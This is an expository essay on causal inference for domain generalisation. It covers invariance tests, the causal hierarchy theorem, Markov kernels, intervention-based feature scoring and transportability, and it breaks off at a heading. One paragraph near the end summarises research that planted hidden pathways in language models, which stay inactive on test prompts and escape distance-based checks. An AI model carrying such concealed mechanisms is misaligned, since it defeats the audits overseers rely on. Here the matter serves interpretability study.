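Under do(Z = 0), the deer rate is 0.1 in park A and 0.5 in park B. Changing the undergrowth from sparse to dense therefore raises the deer rate by 80 percentage points in park A and has no effect in park B.

The photographs leave this open because they never show dense undergrowth in the dry season. For half of the year the undergrowth would have been dense anyway, and planting changes nothing then. Let q be the chance of a deer in the other half of the year once the undergrowth has become dense. Then

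P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) = P(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P(Z = 0) · q = 0.45 + 0.5q

In park A, q is 0.9, and in park B it is 0.1. Every value of q from 0 to 1 is compatible with the same table.

The difference also matters to someone who only wants predictions. A head trained on photographs from both parks learns to predict a deer whenever the undergrowth is dense, and it is right 90% of the time in each. Suppose the model is then used in a third park, where managers choose at random which plots to clear, so Z is independent of the season. If the deer there behave as in park A, the rule is still right 90% of the time. If they behave as in park B, the undergrowth carries no information about them, and the rule is right 50% of the time. We can't determine from the training data which will happen.

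The example also works if Z copies U imperfectly. Suppose the undergrowth matches the season only 90% of the time in both parks, and the deer in park B still follow the season with 10% errors. In park B, a deer then appears in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of photographs with dense undergrowth. If the deer in park A follow the undergrowth with 18% errors, the two joint distributions are again identical, but the label responses to do(Z = 1) are 0.82 in A and 0.5 in B. Recording the season would distinguish these parks, because dry-season photographs with dense undergrowth would show deer 82% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B. The original pair has no such photographs, so recording the season would not distinguish them.

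### Different data, same response

The converse also occurs. Suppose the deer follow the season in both parks, with 10% errors, but the undergrowth follows it with 10% errors in park A and 40% errors in park B. The chance of a deer given dense undergrowth is then:

- Park A: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- Park B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Predictor invariance fails. Class-conditional matching also fails, because 82% of the deer photographs from park A show dense undergrowth, compared with only 58% of those from park B. The label response is still 0.5 in both parks, because planting undergrowth has no effect on the deer in either one.

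Marginal matching still holds here because the undergrowth is dense half of the time in each park. Suppose instead that the undergrowth in park B is always dense in the wet season and is dense 40% of the time in the dry season. It is then dense 70% of the time overall, and all three observational invariances fail, but the label response remains 0.5 in both parks.

A method that enforces predictor invariance would reject Z. That is reasonable for prediction from passively collected photographs, because the rule "dense undergrowth means deer" is much less accurate in B than in A. It is the wrong test for a manager who wants to know whether planting has the same effect everywhere, because invariance of the predictor and invariance of the effect do not imply each other.

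### The causal hierarchy theorem

Examples like the two parks exist for every set of observational data. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved this as part of the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns Pearl's ladder of associations, interventions and counterfactuals. They define a higher rung as collapsing to a lower one, for a given structural causal model, if every other model that agrees with it on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher one. The theorem has two parts:

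- Interventions never collapse to associations. For every model there is another with the same observational distribution and a different interventional distribution.
- Counterfactuals almost never collapse to interventions. The exceptions exist, but they have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being one.

Only the "never" part matters for matched features. Its proof has two cases. If some observed variable affects another in the true model, a second model can reproduce the data with a single hidden variable that determines all the observed ones, so that none of them affects another. Parks A and B are an example, with A as the true model and B as the second. If no observed variable affects another in the true model, the second model can add an effect that cannot be detected in the data.

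Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such a hidden effect, with a treatment X and recovery Y. Two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, describe each patient. Patients receive the treatment if the coins agree. Those with U₁ = 1 recover with or without it. Those with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1 would recover if treated, but their coins disagree, so they never receive the treatment. Those with U₁ = U₂ = 0 never recover. In the data, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated, but treating everyone would raise recovery to three quarters. A feature can therefore be uncorrelated with the label and still affect it.

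The theorem covers models with finitely many observed variables, finitely many values for each, and no causal cycles. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, extended the "never" part to infinitely many variables. In both versions the comparison is between all models over the same observed variables, with any graph and any hidden causes. Assumptions that exclude some of these models can make an effect computable, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem is not a general impossibility result. They list what different amounts of knowledge achieve:

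- If we know the graph and it has no hidden common causes, the graph and the data together determine the effect of every intervention, as long as the data contain the combinations of values that the calculation needs.
- If we know the graph but it includes a hidden common cause, the effect may remain open. Their example has two models with the same graph, in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. The observational distributions are identical, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other. Both X and the hidden variable influence Y in each model, so the gap does not depend on an arrow that does nothing, as it does in the two parks.
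- If we know that there are no hidden common causes but not which way the arrows point, the effect may also remain open. The chains X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X can produce the same data. With a fair coin at the start and 10% errors at each step, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.82 for the first chain and 0.5 for the reversed one.

Assumptions about the equations can replace knowledge of the graph. Ibeling and Icard note that observational data are enough to recover the whole model if there are no hidden common causes, every equation is linear and the noise is not Gaussian.

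The theorem also does not specify which interventional distribution differs. For a binary feature and label, the formula with q shows that the label response can differ. Whenever Z = 0 occurs in the data, P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) can vary over a range of width P(Z = 0). This is the general reason that class-conditional matching does not constrain the response to an intervention, as Cheng and Li remark.

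The theorem compares alternative models of one system. If we treat two such models as two domains, it guarantees that for every observational distribution, some pair of domains shares that distribution but responds differently to an intervention. It does not show that two particular hospitals or parks form such a pair.

### One operator for all interventions

Equal data do not guarantee equal responses, so whether interventions carry over from one domain to another depends on how the domains are related. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) arranged the possible relations in a hierarchy. Their basic tool is the Markov kernel, a rule K that assigns to each value x a probability distribution over new values. For example, K might keep Z and flip Y with probability 0.1. Applying K to every draw from a distribution P produces a new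 distribution, written PK.

Let Pₛ and Pₜ be the observational distributions of a source and a target domain, and let a superscript ι mark the distribution under intervention ι. The four relations, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. Observational consistency: some kernel K satisfies PₛK = Pₜ.
2. Per-intervention consistency: for each intervention ι there is a kernel, possibly a different one each time, that turns Pₛ^ι into Pₜ^ι.
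3. Interventional consistency: a single kernel K satisfies Pₛ^ι K = Pₜ^ι for every intervention in a chosen set.
4. Constructive interventional consistency: this single kernel also acts on each variable separately, and it leaves alone every variable whose mechanism is the same in both domains.

The two weakest relations hold between any two domains. To prove this, let K ignore its input and draw from the target distribution, so that K(x, B) = Pₜ(B) for every value x and every event B. Then

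(PₛK)(B) = Σₓ Pₛ(x) · K(x, B) = Pₜ(B) · Σₓ Pₛ(x) = Pₜ(B)

For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum. The same construction works for each intervention separately. So the existence of a map from one domain's data to another's is not evidence that the domains have anything causal in common.

A map without randomness may not exist. For example, no function of a single fair coin flip gives heads 90% of the time. But Felekis and colleagues note that a suitable function exists, under mild technical conditions, if no single value has positive probability in the source, as with continuous features. An encoder that can identify the domain from the input can apply a different function in each domain, as the one-dimensional encoder of Zhao and colleagues did.

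Parks A and B show how interventional consistency can fail. It requires a single kernel to map park A to park B in three situations: no intervention, do(Z = 0) and do(Z = 1). Nothing confounds the undergrowth with the deer in park A, so the observed distribution there is an equal mixture of the distributions under do(Z = 0) and do(Z = 1). A kernel that maps both of these correctly onto park B must map their mixture onto the equal mixture of park B's interventional distributions, in which all four combinations of undergrowth and deer have probability 0.25. But the observed probabilities in park B are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so no single kernel can work in all three situations.

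A kernel does exist in the opposite direction, from park B to park A. It keeps Z, discards Y, and draws a new Y that equals Z with probability 0.9. This turns park B into park A in all three situations. The kernel is not constructive, because the new value of Y depends on Z. A kernel that changes Y using only its old value could not work, because the deer rate in park B is 50% under both interventions and would have to become 90% under one and 10% under the other.

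Neither interventional consistency nor invariance of the label response guarantees the other. A kernel connects park B to park A even though their responses to do(Z = 1) are 0.5 and 0.9. The two parks where the undergrowth followed the season with 40% and 10% errors both have a response of 0.5, but no kernel maps the first to the second in all three situations. To be correct under both interventions, the kernel has to keep Z unchanged and leave a deer rate of 50% at 50%. Such a kernel cannot move any other deer rate further from 50%, but matching the observed data would require raising the rate with dense undergrowth from 58% to 82%.

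Observational data cannot establish interventional consistency. The observational data are the same whether park A is compared with an exact copy of itself or with park B. The kernel that changes nothing works for every intervention from park A to its copy, but no kernel does so from park A to park B.

If a single kernel exists, we can apply it to the source's interventional distributions to answer every question about those interventions in the target. But each question may have its own valid formula for moving the answer to the target even when no single kernel covers them all, which Felekis and colleagues call the compatibility gap. They extend the constructive version to hidden confounders by treating variables that share a confounder as a block. The extension doesn't cover interventions on only part of a block whose mechanism has changed, such as planting undergrowth in the parks. Where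 no exact kernel exists, they use the best approximate one to derive intervals for the target's response.

### Does the example rest on a coincidence?

One may object that the two-park example depends on a coincidence. Deer follow different cues in each park, and the data agree only because the error rates happen to match. If the deer in park B made errors 11% of the time instead of 10%, the joint distributions would differ. Ibeling and Icard cite a result that supports this objection. For a fixed causal graph, the parameter values that produce independences not implied by the graph have measure zero. Many causal methods rule out such independences by assuming faithfulness. *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) also makes this assumption in its analysis of invariant prediction.

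The objection holds for exact equality, but near-equality causes the same problem, and the parameter values that make two domains look almost the same do not have measure zero. If the error rate in park B is 11%, the label responses to do(Z = 1) are still 0.9 and 0.5. A researcher would need about 15,000 labelled photographs from each park to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 11% errors at the 5% significance level.

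Training also makes coincidences more likely. The measure-zero result applies to variables fixed in advance, whereas a matching method searches many possible features for one whose distributions agree. The feature x₁ in the example by Mahajan and colleagues is such a coincidence, and a strict matching penalty would select it. Ibeling and Icard argue more generally that calling a set of models "small" does not by itself justify ignoring it, and for learned features this search is a specific reason not to ignore it.

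### What a fixed label mechanism adds

A reader could also accept the arithmetic but object that it doesn't apply. The label mechanism differs between parks A and B, whereas in many real problems the label plausibly arises in the same way everywhere. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim note that causally motivated work on domain generalisation commonly assumes this.

Even when two domains share the same label mechanism, they can respond differently to an intervention if their hidden causes differ. Consider parks C and D, and let U = 1 now mean that a site has water. In both parks, deer appear in 90% of photographs from sites with both water and dense undergrowth, and in 10% of all others. In park C, half of the sites have water, and the undergrowth is dense at exactly those sites. In park D, every site has water, and the undergrowth is dense at half of them for unrelated reasons. Both parks produce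 the same table of probabilities as parks A and B, so all three observational invariances hold. If rangers planted dense undergrowth everywhere, deer would appear in 50% of photographs in park C and 90% in park D.

The earlier formula for setting a feature, with the domain written in, shows what has to stay the same:

P(Y | do(Z = z), D) = Σᵤ P(Y | z, u, D) · P(u | D)

The first factor comes from the label mechanism, and the second is the distribution of the hidden causes. If both are the same in every domain, the label response is too. The distribution of Z does not appear in the formula. In the parks where the undergrowth followed the season with 10% and 40% errors, both factors were the same, so the response was invariant even though matching failed. Matching adds nothing to the conclusion if we assume that both factors are the same, and parks A and B and parks C and D show that it does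 not guarantee an invariant response without that assumption.

A fixed mechanism gives only partial help with prediction. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim split the prediction from an input x into two steps:

P(Y | x, D) = Σᵤ P(u | x, D) · P(Y | x, u)

The first factor, which the paper calls abduction, infers the hidden cause from the input. The second, deduction, predicts the label from the input and that cause. The paper illustrates this with panels of people who answer questions about moral dilemmas. Someone with given values answers a given question the same way on every panel, so the second factor is fixed. But panels differ in their members' values and in who chooses to answer which question, so the first factor changes, and so does the best prediction for the same question.

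The training data determine the sum but not the two factors, since many pairs of factors give the same sum. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim therefore assume that the second factor is fixed and that both factors have a simple form in the features of a pretrained network. They then look for the predictor with the best worst-case performance over the domains that remain possible. They tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the relation between colour and label in the training domains is reversed in the target. It reached 76% accuracy, while ERM and CORAL fell to about 10%. The result shows that the assumptions can greatly improve accuracy when they fit the data, but not how much each one contributed. On PACS and OfficeHome, two real-world image benchmarks where the second factor is only approximately fixed, the method was competitive with existing ones.

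Observational comparisons can still count against a combination of assumptions. If Z affects Y, the label mechanism is the same everywhere and there are no hidden common causes, then P(Y | do(Z = z), D) equals P(Y | Z = z, D), and both must be the same in every domain. A clear difference in P(Y | Z, D) between training domains would refute this combination, but agreement would not confirm it, since P(Y | Z, D) is identical in parks A and B even though they violate the assumptions.

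## What does changing a matched feature inside the model show?

Overwriting a feature inside a trained network tests the model response, whereas planting undergrowth in a park tests the label response. If the features match exactly across the training domains, the average model response is the same in all of them. That doesn't show that the feature means the same thing in each domain, or that the true label would respond the same way.

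### Why a coordinate has no fixed meaning

Cheng and Li contrast class-conditional matching with an intervention that replaces coordinate k of the feature vector with an outside value and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. They claim that matching does not constrain the response to this intervention. This holds for the true label, as parks A and B showed.

They also give a reason that does not involve hidden causes. The coordinates of a learned representation are partly arbitrary. Take any smooth one-to-one mapping φ from feature vectors to feature vectors, and build a second network from the first:

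new encoder: φ(h(x))  new head: g(φ⁻¹(z))

The new head undoes φ before it predicts, so the two networks give the same output on every input. Matching doesn't distinguish them either, because if Z has the same distribution in two domains, so does φ(Z). But coordinate k of the new network usually combines several coordinates of the old one.

For example, let the features be a shape S and a texture T, and let the head predict label 1 with probability σ(2(S + T)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). A second network uses the coordinates S + T and S − T, and its head reads only the sum. For an input with S = T = 1, the predictions are:

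| | Coordinates S and T | Coordinates S + T and S − T |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Coordinate 1 set to −1 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Coordinate 2 set to −1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Experiments on the first network show that both coordinates matter equally, while the same experiments on the second show that coordinate 2 has no effect. Each result is correct for the network tested, but it describes that network rather than the images.

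The problem gets worse with several domains, because one encoder can in effect use a different coordinate system in each. Cheng and Li write the features in domain i as Zᵢ = ψᵢ(U), where U denotes the underlying factors and the mapping ψᵢ may vary by domain. A score for coordinate 3 in one hospital then need not apply to coordinate 3 in another. They therefore require semantic alignment, meaning that the same part of the feature vector corresponds to the same factor in every domain. Whether data can reveal such factors is a separate question. Cheng and Li reject intervening on pixels, which would avoid learned coordinates, because there are too many pixels and a single one rarely corresponds to anything meaningful.

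### A coordinate with two meanings

A coordinate can represent different things in different domains even when every observational invariance holds. Suppose a factory sorts parts into two types by shape and then gives each type its own finish. The label Y is the part's type, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Given Y, shape S and texture T are independent, and each is normal with mean Y and variance 1. Shape affects the label and the label affects texture, so the causal graph is S → Y → T. By Bayes' rule, P(Y = 1 | S = s) = σ(2s), and the same formula holds for T.

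Photographs of the parts come from two domains that differ only in lighting. The encoder outputs (S, T) under one lighting and (T, S) under the other, which a single network can do if it detects the lighting. Shape and texture have the same statistical relation to the label, so P(Z, Y) is identical in both domains. Now set coordinate 1 to 2:

- In the first domain this changes the shape before sorting, and P(Y = 1) becomes σ(4), or 0.98.
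- In the second domain it changes the finish after sorting, and P(Y = 1) stays at 0.50.

The factory works the same way in both domains, unlike the parks, which differed in what attracts the deer. The difference in the label response comes entirely from the encoder.

The model's response is the same in both domains. The best head for both is σ(2(z₁ + z₂)). If we overwrite coordinate 1 with 2 in every photograph, the average predicted probability of label 1 is 0.88 in both domains. A researcher who compared these averages to check that coordinate 1 means the same thing under both lightings would find them equal and miss the swap.

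The training loss is the same with or without the swap, because the head gives both coordinates equal weight. A network that ignores the lighting is simpler than one that makes the swap. Cheng and Li argue that an encoder can make the swap, but their experiments do not test whether trained encoders do.

Shape and texture in this example are properties of a physical part. Most learned features are just functions of the image, so it is less clear what setting one would mean outside the network. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, answer that it means changing the image. They consider labels that annotators assign by looking at pictures, and define

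P(Y | do(h(X) = z)) = ∫ P(Y | do(x), c) · P(x | c, h(x) = z) · P(c) dx dc

Here c stands for the unobserved design of the image. The formula describes the label an image would get if someone kept its design and altered its pixels until the feature equaled z. For example, they would add grass to the image to switch on a "grass" feature. Overwriting Z inside the network doesn't produce an image, so an annotator has nothing to label.

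### What matching does guarantee

Cheng and Li's claim is too broad for the model response, as a short derivation that is not in their paper shows. Split the feature vector into a part to overwrite, Z_A, and the rest, Z_B. Draw the replacement r from a distribution Q that is the same in every domain and does not depend on the input. All domains share one head g, whose output lies between 0 and 1. The average model response in domain i is

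Rᵢ = E[ g(r, Z_B) | D = i ]

The head and Q are the same in every domain, so Rᵢ can vary only through P(Z_B | D = i). Exact marginal matching makes this distribution equal across the training domains, so the average responses are equal too, whichever part we overwrite and whatever we replace it with. Janzing and colleagues derived the same kind of average for overwriting some of a program's inputs while the rest keep their usual joint distribution. The derivation here adds only the comparison between domains.

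The same result follows from treating "overwrite, then apply g" as another head, since it is itself a function of Z. If two domains have the same feature distribution, every head has the same average output in both. The argument therefore also applies to edits that add a vector to Z or multiply a coordinate. It applies to the share of predictions that change too, because the predictions before and after the edit depend only on Z and r. It does not apply to edits to an earlier layer, whose activity may still differ between domains.

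With class-conditional matching, the average response among inputs with label y is equal across training domains, and so is the accuracy after replacement. The overall average can still vary with the label frequencies. In the factory example, overwriting coordinate 1 with 2 gives an average prediction of 0.99 for parts of type 1 and 0.78 for parts of type −1. The overall average is 0.88 where half of the parts are type 1 and 0.80 where a tenth are.

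Real features match only approximately. Let e be the total variation distance between two feature distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The average responses then differ by at most e. This follows from a standard inequality, stated for example in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), that the means of a function with values between a and b differ by at most (b − a) times the total variation distance. With e = 0.05, an average predicted probability can differ by at most 5 percentage points. In *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation*, Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz (2020) proved that for any fixed classifier, some labelling rule makes its error rates in the two domains differ by exactly the total variation distance. This distance is therefore the smallest general bound on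 the difference in error rates unless we know more about the labels.

A model's predictions can have the same average in two domains even if switching the domain would change individual predictions. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of conditional independences bounds how often an outcome would stay the same if one of its possible causes had been different, even for a yes-or-no outcome. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ. Half of all outcomes are 1 whichever way the first coin lands, but turning that coin over changes every outcome. Similarly, a classifier could report deer in half of the photographs from each of two cameras and still give the opposite answer for every scene if the other camera had taken the picture.

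The effects of an edit can also vary within a domain. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which the effects of the same kind of edit varied between inputs and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

### Where the guarantee stops

The derivation requires equal distributions, but many training penalties compare only some properties of the distributions. In the earlier example, CORAL misses the difference between hospitals in a feature z₂ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one and standard normal in the other. Suppose there is also an independent feature z₁ with the same distribution in both hospitals, and the head predicts tumour when z₁ + z₂ exceeds 0.9. If we overwrite z₁ with 0, the head predicts tumour for 50% of patches in the first hospital and 18% in the second.

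If the head's raw score is linear in the features, matching the feature means makes the average scores equal, but average probabilities and accuracies can still differ because they are not linear in the score.

Zellinger and colleagues give other conditions under which matching moments is sufficient. They bound the distance between two distributions by a constant times the difference between their moments, plus an error term. The constant depends on how smooth the distributions are. The error term is small if each distribution is close to the one with the highest entropy (the most spread out) among those with the same moments. The two-valued feature in the first hospital is about as far from meeting this entropy condition as possible.

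Maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel has a milder version of the same problem. A small value does not guarantee a small total variation distance. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) gives a bound only for the converse, that distributions close in total variation are also close in maximum mean discrepancy. A head whose output changes sharply between nearby feature values can respond very differently to two distributions that a smooth kernel barely separates.

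The guarantee does not cover new domains, because matching the training domains does not constrain P(Z | D) elsewhere. Suppose the factory opens a plant where a duller finish lowers T by 2 for every part, and the encoder outputs (S, T) there. Overwriting coordinate 1 with 2 now gives an average prediction of 0.50 instead of 0.88, because the texture values left in the vector are lower. The head and the replacement value are unchanged.

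Cheng and Li's claim therefore still holds for the label response, the meaning of a coordinate and new domains. It does not hold for the average model response in exactly matched training domains, apart from differences in label frequencies. This failure matters for their method, which scores features by the model response.

### Scoring features by replacement

The method builds on Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a feature value z and a label y, PNS is the probability that the label would be y if the feature were set to z and would not be y if it were not. Wang and Jordan use PNS to separate useful features from spurious ones. For example, adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog makes annotators label it "dog", but adding grass does not, however often dogs and grass appear together.

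The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) concerns what would happen to the same case under two different settings, so data alone usually do not determine it. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023) rely on two conditions from Pearl in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*. Exogeneity means that the label probabilities are the same whether the feature value is observed or set by intervention. Monotonicity means that changing the feature from one value to the other never moves the label in opposite directions in different cases. Under both conditions, PNS equals P(Y = y) with the feature value minus P(Y = y) without it.

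Cheng and Li avoid these conditions by replacing the true label's response with the model's. Their method works in four steps:

1. Train an encoder whose output consists of K segments, together with a generator that turns the features back into an image. The loss penalises errors in the reconstructed image and changes in the features after decoding and re-encoding. A pretrained network can take the place of this encoder.
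2. Train a head on the full feature vector.
3. Score each segment in every training domain, using replacements from a pool that covers all of them. For necessity, replace the segment and record how often the prediction is still correct. For sufficiency, keep the segment, replace all the others and record how often the prediction is wrong. A good segment has low values for both.
4. Combine the worst values over the training domains, keep the few best segments and train a new head on them.

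With NC for the necessity value and SF for the sufficiency value, the combined score of a segment is

−max SF − max NC − λ · max(1 − M)

where each maximum is over training domains and M is the share of predictions that stay the same when the segment is replaced. Cheng and Li call this last term optional and include it for stability, but it works against necessity. Suppose the head is always right in training. A prediction is then unchanged exactly when it is still correct, so M = NC. With one domain, the score becomes −SF − (1 − λ) · NC − λ. At λ = 1 necessity drops out, and for larger λ the score favours segments that the head doesn't need. Yang and colleagues, whose scores Cheng and Li adapted, use agreement with the opposite sign, so their training discourages it.

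Even without this term, the scores cannot distinguish causes from effects. In the factory example, the classifier that predicts type 1 when z₁ + z₂ is positive has 71% accuracy whether we replace texture and keep shape or replace shape and keep texture. Shape and texture therefore get the same score in both domains, although changing a part's texture never changes its type.

Matching also removes the information that Cheng and Li hope to gain from comparing domains. If P(Z, Y | D) is the same in every training domain, then SF, NC and M are also the same, and taking the worst domain gives the same result as taking any other.

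Under the paper's theorem, segments with causal information score higher on average than spurious ones, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible classifier. One of its assumptions is that the distribution of the spurious factors, given the label, varies across domains. But the features that motivate the paper stay stable across domains for reasons unrelated to the label, such as a shared way of acquiring images. They do not meet this assumption, so the theorem does not apply to them.

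The assumptions also allow redundancy. If two segments each carry enough information to identify a digit, the head may still identify it correctly when either segment is replaced alone, making both look unnecessary.

### Results on digits and PACS

Cheng and Li tested the method on eight versions of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained on the clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast versions. The test versions rotated the digits by 20 degrees, inverted the brightness, or made the strokes thicker or thinner. These are some of the accuracies in per cent:

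| Method | Rotated | Inverted | Thick | Thin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.8 | 9.8 | 90.7 | 38.4 | 57.9 |
| MMD | 96.5 | 34.2 | 93.7 | 52.4 | 69.2 |
| CDANN | 93.6 | 26.8 | 94.4 | 66.3 | 70.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 97.2 | 38.3 | 97.4 | 55.7 | 72.2 |
| Yang and colleagues' method with IRM | 97.1 | 39.3 | 96.4 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Cheng and Li, best three segments | 95.5 | 85.4 | 94.7 | 75.8 | 87.4 |

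The last row gives the published average, but the four accuracies average 87.9%. Compared with IRM, the method gains 47 points on inverted digits and 20 on thin ones, but loses about 2 on rotated digits and 3 on thick ones. Inverted digits account for three quarters of the net gain. ERM's 9.8% accuracy on inverted digits is about what guessing among ten digits would give.

The second test used PACS, which contains art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. Cheng and Li trained on two of these styles and tested on the other two, for all six splits. Their method averaged 91.4%, compared with 83.5% for ERM, 83.9% for MMD and 85.7% for Yang and colleagues' method. It led on five of the six splits, although Cheng and Li describe it as the best on all of them. The exception was training on art and cartoons, after which MMD reached 92.6% on photographs and sketches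 and their method reached 91.4%. Their method's largest lead over the next-best method was 11 points, after training on art and photographs.

Neither test includes a control that trains a new head on three randomly chosen segments from the same encoder. If that control also reached about 87% on the digits, the gain would come from the encoder, the smaller feature vector or the retraining, not from using the scores to choose segments. A comparison that keeps all the segments would also be useful. The ERM row could serve as one, but the paper doesn't say whether that model used the same encoder. The number of selected segments made little difference, with the best two averaging 87.3% on the digits and the best four 86.9%. The tables have no error bars, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

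For now, the results are good evidence that the complete system predicts well on these test domains, but weak evidence for the scoring rule. They don't test the argument about interventions, because they show accuracy rather than how the response to a replacement differs between domains.

### Feature vectors that no input produces

Replacing a segment combines parts of two images, and the result may be a vector that the encoder would never output. Suppose the natural feature vectors fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside any shape other than a box with sides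 parallel to the axes. It also shows that, in practice, three common ways of editing a network's activity shift it away from its natural distribution.

Wang and Jordan arrived at the same box by studying when features can vary separately without causing one another. Under a technical condition, the range of values each of these features can take doesn't depend on the others, even if the features are correlated. This property can be checked without labels, and Wang and Jordan turned it into a training penalty. The loss Cheng and Li use to train their encoder has no such penalty.

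The average responses are still equal for impossible vectors, because this equality follows from the shared head and the matched distributions. But the size of the response may then depend on which head training happened to produce. Suppose z₁ = z₂ for every image in every training domain. Heads with the scores z₁, z₂ and 2z₁ − z₂ agree on all these images, but raising z₁ by 1 inside the network raises their scores by 1, 0 and 2. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point about features in language models: two response functions can fit the same observations and have different slopes in a direction in which the data do not vary.

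Statisticians know this problem from permutation importance, which shuffles one input feature among the examples and measures how much the error grows. Cheng and Li's necessity score is nearly the same procedure applied to a segment. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) tested permutation importance on simulated data with ten features and known effects. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance in random forests and neural networks ranked them above three others with the same effect on the outcome, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. In linear models, the ranking was correct. Shuffling one of the correlated features creates combinations of values with little or no training data nearby, where flexible models extrapolate badly. Segments that tend to vary together could get inflated necessity scores in the same way.

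Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining the model, or shuffling the feature's values only among similar cases. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) develops restricted forms of shuffling that avoid creating unrealistic cases, such as retired children.

Testing only realistic combinations of features can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a program that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where the two are always equal. If we allow only combinations that occur in the data, x₂ gets half of the credit for the output. Changing x₂ on its own correctly shows that the program ignores it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the objection of Aas, Jullum and Løland that such changes evaluate a model on inputs that never occur in the data. *True to the Model or True to the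 Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between the two approaches depends on the application.

For domain generalisation, the choice is not obvious, because a new domain may well contain combinations that were absent in training, such as a familiar animal against an unfamiliar background. Unusual vectors may therefore be relevant. Random replacement produces some of these combinations, but also many that would not occur in any domain.

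An unusual vector can also produce the expected prediction for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an edit could activate them. Liu and Chen tried to identify which of the edits that produced the intended answer had worked through a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, identifying them by the distance between the edited vector and natural ones did worse than chance in all four models. Checking that an edited vector is close to natural ones is therefore not enough to show that the edit worked for the right reason.

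A test that limits later units to their normal range and measures how much of the prediction disappears worked better, but it was unreliable when the pathway kept every unit within that range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on unusual activity in single units. In an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of the successes of one deliberately restricted search method relied on such activity on a grammar task. These rates may not carry over to random replacements in an image classifier, because they come from language models and many of the edits had been optimised to succeed.

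Cheng and Li's generator would allow a direct check of what changing a feature does to the digits. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, change one feature, decode the vector into an image and encode that image again. If other features have changed too, the features are not independent of one another, and the edited vector may have been unnatural. This check would be less sensitive in Cheng and Li's model, because they train their encoder to return the features that the generator received. People could also name the digit in each decoded image, which would measure the label response as Wang and Jordan define it.

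## When does the effect of a feature carry over to another domain?

An experiment measures the label response in one domain, and whether the result holds in another depends on which mechanisms the domains share. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability is a method for determining, from assumptions about those mechanisms, which experimental results carry over and what adjustments they need.

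The theory has a source domain, where researchers can run experiments, and a target domain, where they can only observe. X is the variable that someone sets, such as a treatment, Y is the outcome, and Z is a recorded characteristic, such as age. The aim is to find P*(y | do(x)), the distribution of Y when X is set to x, where the asterisk marks the target domain.

### Drawing a selection diagram

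Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures how well a treatment works in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, and nobody has run the trial there. A selection diagram records what the two cities have in common:

1. Draw the causal graph that both cities share. Here it has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, because age affects both who seeks treatment and how well they do.
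2. For each variable, ask whether its mechanism, including the distribution of its hidden causes, might differ between the cities.
3. Wherever it might differ, add a node S with an arrow into that variable. If only the age distribution differs, the diagram gains one arrow, S → Z.

S acts as a switch between the cities, so P*(y | do(x)) equals P(y | do(x), s*), where s* is the setting for New York. Each missing arrow is an assumption. If there is no S node at Y, for example, we assume that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. An S node marks only a possible difference, so adding an unnecessary one is safe, but fewer results will carry over. If there is an S node at every variable, the trial in Los Angeles doesn't help us estimate the effect in New York.

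Hidden common causes can require more than one S node. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, describe patients whose diet and exercise, both unrecorded, affect their blood pressure and their use of a diabetes drug. If these habits differ between Houston and Boston, blood pressure and drug use both need an S node, even though their equations are the same in the two cities. The same rule applies to parks C and D, which differed in the share of sites with water but not in how deer responded to water and undergrowth. If nobody records the water, the diagram needs an S node at Y.

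### The transport formula

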